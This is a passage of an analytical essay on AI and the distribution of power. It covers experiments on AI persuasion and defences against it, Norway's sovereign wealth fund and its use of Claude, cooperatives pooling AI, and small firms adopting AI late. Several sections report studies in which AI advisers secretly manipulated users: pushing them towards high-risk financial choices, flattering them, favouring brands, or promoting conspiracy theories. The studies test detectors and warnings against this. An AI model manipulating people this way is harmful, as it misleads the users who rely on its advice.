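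Quiz takers also became more resistant to Claude. Its lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about 1 point with each question, mainly because people followed its wrong advice less often. After confidently rejecting a wrong answer from Claude, people followed its advice less on later questions. This defence only works if people already know some of the answers, and a voter listening to claims about housing or trade may never find out which were false.

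AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect was still present two months later. The AI seems to have persuaded people with good reasons, since it was arguing against claims that are generally false. But in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, and that people aren't inherently less susceptible to an AI that misleads them than to one that informs them.

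The truth did have some advantages in these experiments. Large changes of belief were more common when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one, and a later correction could reverse the effect of arguing for one. Telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. But that instruction protects a listener only if whoever runs the AI chooses to give it.

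### Would it work outside a paid survey?

The participants in these experiments were taking paid surveys, whereas most voters would ignore a stranger who wanted to discuss housing policy for 15 minutes. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their pay, but they stayed for seven on average. This suggests that people will continue such a conversation once it has begun, but it doesn't suggest that many would start one unpaid.

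Real campaigns may therefore achieve much smaller effects, but an AI can talk to far more people than a team of volunteers can. Suppose a town has 50,000 voters, and volunteers hold 500 conversations that each shift an opinion by 7 points. The average shift across the town is 0.07 points. If an AI holds 5,000 conversations that each shift an opinion by about 6.5 points, half the effect found in the experiments, the average shift is 0.65 points. The conversation counts are invented, but they show how AI could keep its advantage even if its effect is weaker outside the laboratory. An AI that can't reach voters, because messaging services block it or nobody replies, would have no such advantage.

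AI is not always more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies and found no significant overall difference between the two. Results varied with the model, the subject and the form of the conversation. In a follow-up to the quiz experiment, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive than people overall, though it was better at arguing for wrong answers. The 2026 experiments used newer models in long conversations, so they are a better guide to what current AI can do in that setting, but they are less informative about phone calls or town hall meetings. The human persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, and someone's sister or doctor might be more persuasive than any debater.

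Persuaders on opposite sides may also cancel each other out. If their effects add up, a listener who hears an AI on one side and an elite debater on the other ends up 4.6 points closer to the AI's side. If both sides have equally good AI, she ends up where she started. This balance helps people without AI only when someone with AI happens to share their view. Two national parties may neutralise each other on immigration, but if both want to close a village's railway line, the villagers have to argue against both. Equal access wouldn't remove every imbalance either. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models can decide which positions the models will argue for.

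### Defences that need no AI

The simplest defence is to avoid AI persuaders altogether, but Christiano doubted that people would accept such restrictions. In the quiz, someone who refused to talk to Claude would have avoided its bad advice but also missed the 12-point gain from its good advice. She may also not know when she is talking to an AI. A label would tell her, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

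Warning people that an AI may be trying to persuade them seems to help more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed political questions with an AI that tried to change their minds. Some of them first read a few sentences explaining that people can instruct AI to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in opinion by about 48% (±11 percentage points), an average of about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

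If a warning also halved the effect of the AI in the British experiments, a 13-point shift would become about 6.5 points, close to what the professional canvassers achieved. This comparison is rough because the models and topics differed. The warning study has not yet been peer reviewed, and its participants read the warning right before the conversation. A persuader has no reason to display a warning, so a platform or a law would have to require it. People may also stop noticing a message they see every day.

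The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. But Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning makes people resist true and useful arguments. A warning that halves the effect of every AI conversation would also halve the benefit of conversations that correct false beliefs.

Longer preparation doesn't necessarily help more. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI that sometimes flattered them or favoured particular brands. Briefing people on these tricks beforehand did not significantly reduce how often they followed the AI's manipulative recommendations, though with only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Eighty percent of participants flagged no manipulative messages.

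People could also wait before acting. If about 60% of an AI's effect on someone's opinion disappears within a month, as in the 2025 political experiments, she will be much closer to her original view if she waits that long. Consumer law already gives buyers a short cooling-off period for some purchases. A similar delay before large donations or pension changes would protect people without requiring any skill from them. But the delay would weaken good arguments as well as bad ones, and a persuader with enough time could talk to the person again. Cooling-off periods also wouldn't help voters, who can't cancel their votes after an election.

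She can also adopt a fixed rule, such as never giving money during a first conversation. She doesn't have to judge an argument to follow the rule, so a cleverer argument won't defeat it unless it persuades her to abandon the rule. The rule will sometimes make her miss a good offer.

When she can't postpone a question, she might follow a source she trusts, such as a friend, a trade union or a newspaper. She then needs to judge the source rather than every claim, though that can be hard too, as it is with a hired expert. The finding that corrections can reverse the effect of a conspiracy argument is encouraging, but somebody has to know what needs correcting. Journalists can check a television advertisement because everybody sees the same one, but they can't check a million private conversations in which an AI makes different claims to each person.

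### AI as a bodyguard

One AI might warn people while another argues with them. Smith and colleagues tested a tool called DISARM on 488 people who asked an AI for advice. The AI secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as pushing someone who wanted financial advice towards high-risk decisions. DISARM marked manipulative phrases, named the tactic and explained the AI's hidden motive. People who had the tool moved 78% less towards the AI's aim than those without it.

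The manipulative AI planned each message in advance, and the DISARM tool received these plans, which no real user would have. The researchers had also tried to identify manipulation from the text alone, but their two human judges agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with either of them. The 78% therefore measures what a person might gain from a nearly perfect detector, which the researchers could not build.

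The tool in *AI Watchdog* used a separate model from the one giving advice and had only the conversation to work from. With immediate warnings, people followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% without any tool, a reduction of about a quarter. A version that also made people write a response to each warning did not significantly reduce the figure. These results aren't directly comparable with Orchinik and Rand's, because following a recommendation is different from changing a political opinion. Still, a few sentences of plain text appear to compare well with the AI protection available so far, which is good news for people who can't afford any.

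A law could give tools like DISARM some of the information they lack by requiring companies to disclose the goals they give their AI. Customers in Erlei's experiment earned more when they could see an expert AI's goal. The benefit is less clear for political persuasion, since Orchinik and Rand found that telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. Disclosing the AI's tactics might help more, but a company that wanted to manipulate people would have a strong reason to hide them, and an anonymous persuader using a downloaded model could ignore the law.

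## Pension funds, credit unions and cooperatives that buy AI for their members

A household that cannot pay for capable AI alone may be able to pay for it with a million others. Pension funds, credit unions and cooperatives have long hired lawyers, traders and engineers for their members this way, and some now use AI too. Taylor's theorem guarantees a large coalition its share only if its members can make the same moves as their rivals. Pooled access, meaning the use of capable AI through an organisation that many people own or fund together, might let them make those moves.

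### What 5.6 million Norwegians own together

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the state's income from oil and gas. It received its first deposit in 1996 and is now the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, worth more than $2 trillion, according to Observer's *Norway Oil Fund CEO Nicolai Tangen Pushes Back on Tech Caps* (2026). The fund belongs to the Norwegian people as a whole, and no individual has an account in it. The Ministry of Finance sets its strategy, and Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), an arm of the central bank, runs it.

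At the end of 2025, NBIM valued the fund at 21,268 billion kroner, or about 3.8 million kroner for each Norwegian. Shares in 7,201 companies made up 71% of it, and most of the rest was in bonds. The fund owned an average of 1.5% of the shares in the world's listed companies, although Norwegians are less than 0.1% of the world's population.

Even this fund usually has to wait for an AI company to go public before it can buy a stake, as small savers do, because the ministry decided in 2024 not to give it general permission to invest in unlisted shares.

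About half of NBIM's staff build their own tools with Anthropic's Claude, according to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026). They use these tools to monitor companies, prepare for meetings and rehearse contract negotiations. When a company enters the share portfolio, language models search public information for signs of forced labour, corruption or fraud, including news in local languages that data suppliers often miss. Employees review the results before acting on them. NBIM says it has several times sold shares in companies flagged this way before the rest of the market reacted.

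Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which manages Norway's government pension fund, does not yet let AI make investment decisions because the tools still make errors. It does use AI to help decide when to trade and to predict changes in market indexes. Trading on those predictions puts the fund among the traders who profit at the expense of ordinary index funds. According to its *Strategy 28*, NBIM wants to halve its manual processes by 2028, but it expects AI to support human judgement, not replace it.

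### How much the AI has earned

Nicolai Tangen, the head of NBIM, told parliament in May 2026 that AI had raised productivity by more than 20%. He explained in *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) that this number comes from an internal survey in which employees reported on their own use. The figure also matches a goal he had set three years earlier, according to *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund* (King, 2026). Tangen once called firms that don't adopt AI "complete morons", so employees who had noticed no gain had some reason not to report that.

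On a sales page, Anthropic's *Transform financial services with Claude*, Tangen puts the gain at about 20%, "equivalent to 213,000 hours". The hours are probably the 20% estimate in another unit rather than a separate measurement, since one fifth of the working time of 680 people is 213,000 hours if each works about 1,570 hours a year.

Even if the estimate is right, saving a fifth of NBIM's internal costs would add less than 0.005% a year, because those costs were only 0.023% of the fund in 2025. To matter much to the fund's owners, AI would have to improve what the fund buys and sells. The fund has not cut its staff, which grew from 572 to 678 between 2022 and 2025, though Tangen told lawmakers in May 2025 that he expected no further growth (Fortune, 2025).

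Trading costs are better evidence because they don't depend on how productive people feel. Tangen said the fund had cut them by 30%, or 4.8 billion kroner, between 2023 and 2025, and that AI was a significant part of the effort. NBIM's review of the same three years puts the saving at 5.8 billion kroner and attributes some of it to better market conditions. Even if AI had produced the whole 4.8 billion, the saving would be about 860 kroner per Norwegian, or 0.02% of the fund.

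The fund's owners also have a stricter test, which compares the fund's return with a benchmark that the ministry sets from a mixture of share and bond indexes. NBIM publishes the difference. The table gives the average yearly effect of the main activities from 2023 to 2025, in percentage points.

| Activity | Effect on return compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Trading and small departures from the share index | +0.06 |
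| Choice of shares by NBIM's own staff | −0.02 |
| Choice of shares by outside managers | +0.06 |
| Bonds | +0.12 |
| Property and renewable energy | −0.39 |
| Whole fund | −0.31 |

(Other decisions, such as holding slightly fewer shares than the benchmark, account for the rest.)

Property investments caused most of the shortfall, and AI had little to do with that. But during three years in which staff adopted AI throughout their work, their stock picks added nothing to returns. Three years is too short to show that AI failed to help, since the result might have been worse without it. Still, NBIM's *Strong return on the fund's investments* reports a shortfall of 50 billion kroner in 2025 alone, which is ten times the saving on trading costs.

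Norwegians have gained far more from AI by owning the companies that sell it. The fund earned 1,614 billion kroner in five years from the seven largest American technology companies, over 300 times the 4.8 billion. Not all of this gain came from AI, and much of it could disappear if share prices fall. But a saver with an ordinary index fund earned much the same return on the same companies without using AI.

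### Why a large fund can do what a small one cannot

*Is Bigger Better?* (Dyck and Pomorski, 2011) found that the largest company and public pension plans earned 0.43–0.50 percentage points a year more than smaller ones. Between a third and a half of this difference came from lower costs, because large plans managed more of their money themselves, at no more than a third of the cost of outside managers. They also put more into assets such as property and private companies, and earned more on them.

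*Bigger is better in pension funds, researchers find* (2011) reports that the largest plans averaged $37 billion and the smaller ones $1 billion, and that the difference could make a pension 13% larger after a full working life. That figure is about right for someone who pays in the same amount each year for 40 years and earns around 5%. If two groups start with equal wealth and their annual growth rates differ by 0.45 percentage points, they would hold about 53% and 47% of the total after 30 years.

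Large plans have an advantage partly because they can spread the cost of a team over more assets. If a team that selects, tests and supervises AI costs $10 million a year, a $1 billion plan spends 1% of its assets on it annually, more than the team could reasonably hope to earn back. A $37 billion plan spends 0.03%. Large plans can also bargain. *Scale Economies, Bargaining Power, and Investment Performance* (Devries, Kalfa and colleagues, 2023) found that large plans negotiate lower fees with outside managers and get into better-performing funds.

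AI might reduce the advantage of size, because a supplier can rent the same model to a small plan and charge it only for what it uses. But the model is only part of the cost, and a small plan that starts renting Claude won't have the clean data or technical staff of a large fund. NBIM moved its data to a modern platform in 2018 and spent years cleaning it, and more than 300 of its employees now help to develop its technology.

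Size doesn't guarantee good results either. Norway's fund is far larger than any plan in the study's small group, and Dyck and Pomorski found that large plans did well in property. Yet the fund's unlisted property earned 2.75% a year from 2017 to 2025, while the shares and bonds it sold to buy the property earned 4.89%. NBIM concedes that its size may limit how far it can beat the market, since an investor that owns 1.5% of everything moves prices when it trades. Large plans may also have done better partly because well-run organisations can afford good managers. If so, merging two badly run plans would gain less than the study suggests.

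### Credit unions sharing a supplier

A credit union is a savings and lending institution owned by its customers, who usually have one vote each, however much they have saved. Most are tiny next to Norway's fund. A credit union with 20,000 members that wanted a team costing $2 million a year would have to charge each member $100 a year. If 50 such credit unions hired the team together, each member would pay $2 a year. Credit unions already share costs when they jointly own a service company or buy the same software from one supplier.

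Members benefit differently than the owners of an investment fund do. A credit union can use AI to detect fraud or process loans more cheaply, and pass on the savings as better interest rates. The credit union then has AI, but a member buying a car still has to negotiate with the dealer's AI without its help.

A credit union could do more for a member by offering an agent that bargains on her behalf. If it finances thousands of cars, it can see what its members paid and find out which agent gets the lowest prices. Like Anthropic's volunteers, a single car buyer probably couldn't tell this from her own deals. The credit union has a reason to tell its members because they own it.

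If 50 credit unions use the same lending model and it wrongly rejects people with irregular incomes, those applicants will be rejected at a second credit union too. Buying through the joint service company also gives members less influence over the choice of AI, because the board they elect represents just one of the 50 credit unions with a say.

### Owners who want different things

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann explains in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) why some firms belong to their customers, suppliers or workers while most large ones belong to investors. Customers who own a firm have less to fear from overcharging, because any profit comes back to them. But owners also have to supervise the managers, bear the risk and make decisions together. Joint decisions take little time or money when all the owners want the same thing, as investors do when each wants the highest return.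 They become slow and expensive when the owners use the firm in different ways.

A hypothetical farm cooperative of 60 wheat growers and 40 dairy farmers can afford one AI adviser, and each member must pay 100 a year towards it.

| | Value to a wheat grower | Value to a dairy farmer | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat adviser | 300 | 0 | 18,000 |
| General adviser | 200 | 400 | 28,000 |

In a vote, the wheat growers choose the wheat adviser, which is worth 10,000 less in total than the general adviser, and the dairy farmers pay 100 each for nothing. Both groups would be better off if they chose the general adviser and each dairy farmer paid 165 into a fund for the wheat growers. Each wheat grower would receive 110, enough to make them prefer the general adviser, and each dairy farmer would still gain 135. But this deal is hard to negotiate because nobody knows exactly what the advisers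 are worth to anyone else, and each side has a reason to exaggerate. A cooperative that grows only wheat would avoid the problem because its members would agree on the wheat adviser.

A worker cooperative faces a harder version of this problem, because the AI may replace some of its owners. Suppose 50 people own a translation firm, and AI could do the work of 30 of them. If the owners know which 30 would be replaced, those 30 can outvote the rest and reject the AI, but the firm will fall behind competitors that use it. If all 50 do the same work, they could adopt the AI, shorten everyone's hours and share the income, as long as customers keep paying enough. An investor-owned firm would decide faster, but the 30 would probably lose their jobs and receive none of the profit.

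Norway's fund avoids most such arguments by giving its manager one aim, the highest possible return at an acceptable risk. When its owners also want something else, the problems Hansmann described appear at once. NBIM used to exclude companies on the advice of an independent ethics council. In November 2025, after a dispute about the fund's investments in Israel, the government appointed a committee to review the rules by 15 October 2026 and stopped new exclusions in the meantime. NBIM calculates that ethical exclusions had lowered the return on its share index by only 0.03 percentage points a year since 2006, yet the disagreement over them halted the procedure for most of a year.

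AI is becoming another such subject. Technology made up about 32% of the fund's shares in mid-2026, up from 20% five years earlier. Observer reports that in September Tangen and the governor of the central bank advised the ministry against caps on single companies or sectors. In the commentary *Kan Oljefondet bygge Norges KI-fremtid?* ("Can the Oil Fund build Norway's AI future?"), Haraldsen (2026) proposes spending some of the money on AI in Norway. Norwegians who fear a bubble own the same fund as those who want a national AI, and none of them can withdraw their part to act on their own opinion.

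### Managers, members and the company that owns the model

A pool can be cheap when it has no outside owners to profit from high fees. Norway's fund cost 0.04% of its value to run in 2025, whereas the high-fee American funds in the copycat study charged 1.44% in the 1990s. Ownership explains only part of this difference, because Norway's fund also saves money by being huge and mostly following an index.

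Pooling also helps clients who can't judge an expert's work, because a pool can employ people to test the AI. Its members then need to judge only the pool. Norwegians can do this unusually precisely, without understanding language models, by comparing the fund's return each year with its benchmark, which is roughly what they would have earned by holding the market. A credit union member can likewise compare its interest rates with a bank's, but if an AI refuses her loan, she can't tell whether it made a mistake.

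Managers may still follow their own interests or persist with a poor plan. In five of the nine years from 2017 to 2025, the Norwegian fund's property investments did worse than the assets it had sold to buy them. Nothing suggests bad faith, but the board did not adopt a new property strategy until late 2025, even though the fund's own accounts clearly showed the loss. An AI programme that wasted money would be harder to spot, because the accounts don't show what the AI earned. The main evidence would be a user survey, presented by a manager who had promised that the programme would succeed.

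A pool that rents its AI also depends on whoever owns the model. Suppose it would cost a cooperative $6 million to move its data and retrain its staff for another supplier. Over a three-year contract, its current supplier can charge up to $2 million a year more than a rival before the cooperative would save money by leaving. The cooperative can strengthen its bargaining position by keeping its data in a form that any model can use, or by maintaining a substitute, such as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A large pool can afford the staff for this more easily than a household can.

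A pooled fund cannot secure access to the best AI for its members by buying the supplier. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest, may hold at most 10% of the votes in a listed company, and Anthropic's founders control a majority of that company's votes regardless of how much of it the public owns. If a supplier kept its best model for itself, even Norway's fund would have to bargain for access or ask its government to help.

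### A vote in place of a choice

Each Norwegian's part of the fund, 3.8 million kroner, is more than most people in the world will ever save, but she can't sell it, leave it to her children or move it out of technology shares. Investors in an index fund usually have no say in how it votes, but they can sell. A Norwegian can vote in parliamentary elections, where the fund is one issue among dozens and she is one of several million voters.

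Parliament doesn't decide how the fund uses its shares either. NBIM invests and votes independently of the ministry, which protects the fund from politicians who might use it for their own purposes but also gives its owners less control. From 2023 to 2025 it voted on 334,302 proposals at 33,499 shareholder meetings. Hardly any citizen could follow even one month's proposals. Tangen says Claude has made the voting more efficient.

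Through the fund, Norwegians have influence together that none of them would have alone. Companies agree to meet an investor of this size, and other shareholders tend to vote the same way once it announces its vote. But it is nearly always a small minority owner, and its own rules keep it from coordinating votes with other investors, employing lobbyists or approaching foreign governments. In Christiano's terms, the nation has a great deal of flexible influence, since a future parliament can decide what the money is for. An individual Norwegian has very little, and if her wishes differ from the majority's, the fund may use her share for ends she opposes.

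People could keep more control by pooling only what they agree on. Farmers might share the cost of testing AI advisers and then each choose their own. They would lose some bargaining power over the price, but dairy farmers wouldn't have to pay for advice about wheat.

### People outside every pool

The gains from size go to people who already belong to one of these groups. A pension plan needs an employer who pays into it, a credit union needs members with some money to deposit, and a farm cooperative needs people who own or rent land. Someone who does casual work for cash and rents a room may qualify for none of them. Norway's fund includes every citizen without requiring a contribution, but this was possible because the country had oil to sell and only a few million people to share the proceeds.

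People outside the pools also pay for part of what the pools earn. In 2025 the positioning of Norway's fund, which includes trades around index changes and company events, added 0.18 percentage points to its return, or about 32 billion kroner. Some of that came from saved costs, but by Sharpe's arithmetic the rest came from other investors, including small savers and small pension plans whose managers don't have the fund's traders or AI.

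The same can happen with prices. If a buying cooperative with good AI gets a discount from a wholesaler, the wholesaler may try to recover the money from shops that buy alone. Competition limits this, since those shops may be able to buy elsewhere. Where they can't, the cooperative protects its members partly by making outsiders easier targets. This gives outsiders a stronger reason to join, if the cooperative will take them.

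New members add buying power, but a cooperative has some reason to refuse them. A poor member may cost more to serve than she pays in, and each new kind of member makes it harder to agree. Hansmann's account suggests that the pools that work best will often be narrow, made up of people with similar jobs, crops or savings. A state can include everybody by law and pay for those who cannot contribute, but it then has to govern people who agree on much less.

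## Small firms: copying larger competitors and adopting AI late

A small firm outside any buying group can still copy what its competitors do openly, and it can rent an AI model on its own. But firms often leave profitable business methods unused for years, even when those methods are no secret.

### Textile mills that ignored well-known methods

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on what happens when consultants bring these methods into factories. The experiment covered 17 textile firms between 2008 and 2011, according to IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*. The firms were large, so they had more money and staff for copying than a small workshop has. Consultants examined the plants and recommended improvements. In some plants, chosen at random, they also stayed to help managers carry out the recommendations.

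Plants that received only the recommendations typically didn't adopt the more complex practices, such as daily meetings about quality, according to Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials. Where the consultants stayed, defects fell by about a third, stocks of materials fell by a sixth, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Annual profit rose by about $325,000. At commercial rates the work would have cost about $250,000, which the added profit would have covered in around nine months.

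J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* offers what it calls a speculative explanation. Managers knew that other firms measured defects and idle machine time but apparently didn't believe this would raise their own profits. They had often never heard of the less common practices. A mill owner can see a rival counting defects without learning how it affects the rival's profits, unlike the imitator in Duersch's games, who sees what his rival earned from each act.

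Four of the five economists returned to the mills in 2017. Many of the practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firms, but few had demonstrably spread to other firms in the study. The plants that received the full help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted.

### GPT-4 as a business adviser in Kenya

An AI adviser might replace the consultants at a tiny fraction of their price. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 test of this idea with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, including farms, restaurants and internet cafés. Half could send unlimited questions over WhatsApp to an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4, which usually replied with three to five practical suggestions. The other half received ordinary business guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used.

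On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. The estimate was precise enough to rule out an average gain as large as the best results from earlier experiments with office tasks. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made businesses that had been below the median before the trial perform nearly 10% worse, while those above it may have gained more than 15%. In the 2024 version, the statistical evidence was stronger for the loss (p = 0.007) than for the gain (p = 0.07).

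If a weak shop and a strong one had sales of 40 and 60 before the trial, these effects would change them to 36 and 69. The weak shop's share of their combined sales would fall from 40% to 34%, although both had the same adviser.

### Choosing which advice to follow

The two groups of owners asked similar questions and received similar answers. Otis and colleagues trained a program to guess from an owner's questions whether the business was strong or weak, and it was right only 49% of the time. The average owner received roughly two dozen suggestions, and the groups differed in what they did with them.

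Among weak businesses, about 51% of those with the assistant reported price cuts or advertising, compared with 39% of those without it. Strong businesses more often reported changes that suited their situation. One café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash introduced a detergent that customers wanted.

A price cut is easy to make, but it can reduce profit. A shop that buys bottles of oil at 8 each and sells 100 a month at 10 each earns 200. After a 10% discount it earns only 1 per bottle, so it has to sell twice as many bottles to earn the same. An owner who doesn't work this out may follow the advice and lose money, even if the same advice worked for another shop.

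This explanation is plausible but unproven. Otis and colleagues call their analysis of the texts exploratory, and it relies on owners' own accounts of what they changed. Stronger businesses may also have had more cash to carry out the better ideas, so judgement may explain only part of the split. The review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) also lists the owner's expertise among the conditions that change AI's effects, along with personal traits and ways of using it.

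### What newer experiments add

The Kenyan trial is now mainly of historical interest as a test of AI's quality. The first version of GPT-4 scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Epoch AI reports that by April 2026 a model anyone could download scored 152. A better assistant might ask about a shop's costs before suggesting a discount, so the shop's owner would need less judgement.

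In *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), the researchers gave some of 515 fast-growing startups examples of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These startups found 44% more uses for AI than the rest, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. So firms can copy ways of using AI, at least when somebody collects the examples for them and they can adapt what they see.

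Revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, which fits the Kenyan finding that strong businesses benefit more. A typical startup therefore shouldn't expect its revenue to nearly double. The experiment varied what firms knew about using AI, so it doesn't show whether a modern assistant would still harm a struggling shop.

A small seller can avoid having to choose which advice to follow if a service it already uses has AI built in. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven experiments in 2023 and 2024 on an online marketplace where most sellers are small businesses. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions raised sales by up to 16.3%, compared with offering no such help. Better search and product descriptions added 2–3%, and the advertising tools had no detectable effect on sales. Smaller and newer sellers may have gained more,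 but the estimates are too imprecise to tell. The sellers needed no skill to benefit, but if the marketplace gives every seller the same tool, there is no particular reason to expect small sellers to gain ground on large ones.

Researchers have also registered trials of newer tools with owners like those who did badly in Kenya. Anderson (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, describes a trial with entrepreneurs in Kampala that was due to run until November 2026. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026) covers a similar population in Tanzania, and *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (2026) covers informal businesses. David Holtz, a researcher on the Kenyan trial, told Columbia Business School that human coaches may help owners use AI advice. He estimates that the assistant costs a few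 dollars per person, so coaching would probably make up most of the cost.

### How many small firms use AI

The U.S. Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees said they had, as did 32% of those with 100 to 249 and fewer than 20% of those with four or fewer. Between December and May, use grew among firms with at least 20 employees and didn't change significantly among smaller ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* uses the same survey to show that by August, roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest reported using AI.

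Older figures aren't comparable because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails, and it now asks about use in any business function. Judging from the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms were using AI in mid-2025 under the old wording. The figure was 17–20% from December under the new wording, so some of the apparent doubling comes from the change in wording.

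The new question still does not distinguish a bakery that once asked a chatbot for a slogan from a bank that has reorganised its lending around AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses a more detailed version of the survey and finds that 57% of the firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50–60% used AI at all.

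Large firms also have more people who might use AI. If every worker had the same 5% chance of using it, a firm with four workers would have a 19% chance of having at least one user, and a firm with 250 would almost certainly have one. A gap between small and large firms in the survey therefore needn't mean that people in small firms use AI less. Many workers also use AI without their firm reporting it. By November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for work, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), but firms that reported using AI employed only about 32% of the workforce.

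Small firms in poorer countries are probably further behind. ANDE's *AI Is Moving Fast* summarises a 2025 World Bank report which found that AI was spreading quickly among people but slowly among firms, and that most small businesses in developing economies had not yet adopted it.

### What it costs to wait for an open model

A small firm that can afford a subscription can use many leading models as soon as they go on sale. If the developers raise prices or withhold their models, the firm can wait for an open-weight model that performs as well. Epoch AI compared the best open and closed models on each day from January to May 2026 and found that the open ones were four months behind on average.

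In that figure, an open model counts as caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the average delay is six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the real delay may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. Companies also don't always release their best closed models, so the comparison omits some of them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses another index, on which an open model from June 2026 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model was already well ahead of both.

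The table applies the fixed-delay formula to two firms of equal size, one of which gets the AI late. Growth of 20% a year here means a firm worth 100 is worth 120 a year later.

| Delay | Late firm's share if both grow 20% a year | Late firm's share if both double every year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 48.5% | 44.2% |
| 6 months | 47.7% | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 45.5% | 33.3% |
| 2 years | 41.0% | 20.0% |

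A firm that wants to run the model on its own ordinary computer might face a one-year delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of the leading ones within a year. At moderate growth, even this delay sets the firm back by less than 5 percentage points. If the firm then takes another year to reorganise its work, it loses about as much again.

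The delay would do more harm if it kept getting longer. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Two averages are weak evidence of a trend, but the delay may have lengthened by a month between the middles of the two periods, about 21 months apart. If it did and kept lengthening at that pace, a late firm in a market growing 20% a year would in effect grow about 1 percentage point more slowly. Its share would be about 42% after 30 years instead of staying at 48%.

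Waiting also has benefits. Suppose an AI system would cost a firm 30 to install today or 10 in a year, and would earn it 1 a month. By waiting a year, the firm gives up 12 in profit but saves 20 on installation. It can also learn from earlier adopters' mistakes and see which uses were profitable. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard warns that a firm that commits too early to one AI provider may be stuck with a system that no longer suits it six months or a year later.

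### When a few months are enough to lose the market

These calculations assume that the late firm can still do what its rival did. It can't if the customers it would have won have already committed permanently to the rival. Suppose customers enter a new market at a steady rate over a fixed period, choose one of two equally good firms, and never switch. If the second firm arrives four months late, it misses everyone who chose before then and wins half of the rest.

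| Period in which customers choose | Share of the firm that is four months late |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 47% |
| 1 year | 33% |
| 6 months | 17% |
| 4 months | 0% |

A hairdresser who starts using AI four months late loses little, because her customers choose again every few weeks. A firm that sells accounting software may lose a lot, because a business that has moved its records into a competitor's system has good reason to stay. The late firm can still catch up slowly if some customers switch. If it starts with no customers, and each month 2% of all customers reconsider and split equally between it and one rival, it has 11% of the market after a year and 35% after five. By then the rival may have spent its extra profits on something the late firm can't match.

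A firm also needs to find out what works in its own business, and large firms have an advantage in this that new model releases don't remove. The marketplace studied by Fang and colleagues ran its tests on samples of up to tens of millions of users or products. A shop with 1,000 online visitors a month, 3% of whom buy something, would need about 1.1 million visitors to detect a 3% improvement in that rate (to 3.09%) with an ordinary statistical test. That would take more than 90 years. The owner could easily keep a useless tool or abandon a good one. Small firms can share test results through a trade association, but a result from one shop may not hold in another.

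Meanwhile, the large firm can adopt one tool after another. The marketplace used generative AI in a handful of processes in 2023, but had more than 40 applications in 2024 and more than 60 in 2025. A small firm that tries to copy each one four months later may manage the first few and then fall further behind, because each takes the owner's time as well as money.

The badly managed mills in India stayed in business despite their competitors' better methods. Bloom and colleagues think this was because managers' limited time kept well-run firms from expanding much. Many small firms may owe their survival to the same limit, and AI could weaken it by doing part of the managers' work. In the 2026 experiment, the startups that learned how others used AI earned far more revenue than the rest, with no greater demand for staff. If larger firms can expand in the same way, they may take small competitors'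 customers, whom they previously had no time to serve.

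## Poor states and restricted AI for cyber defence

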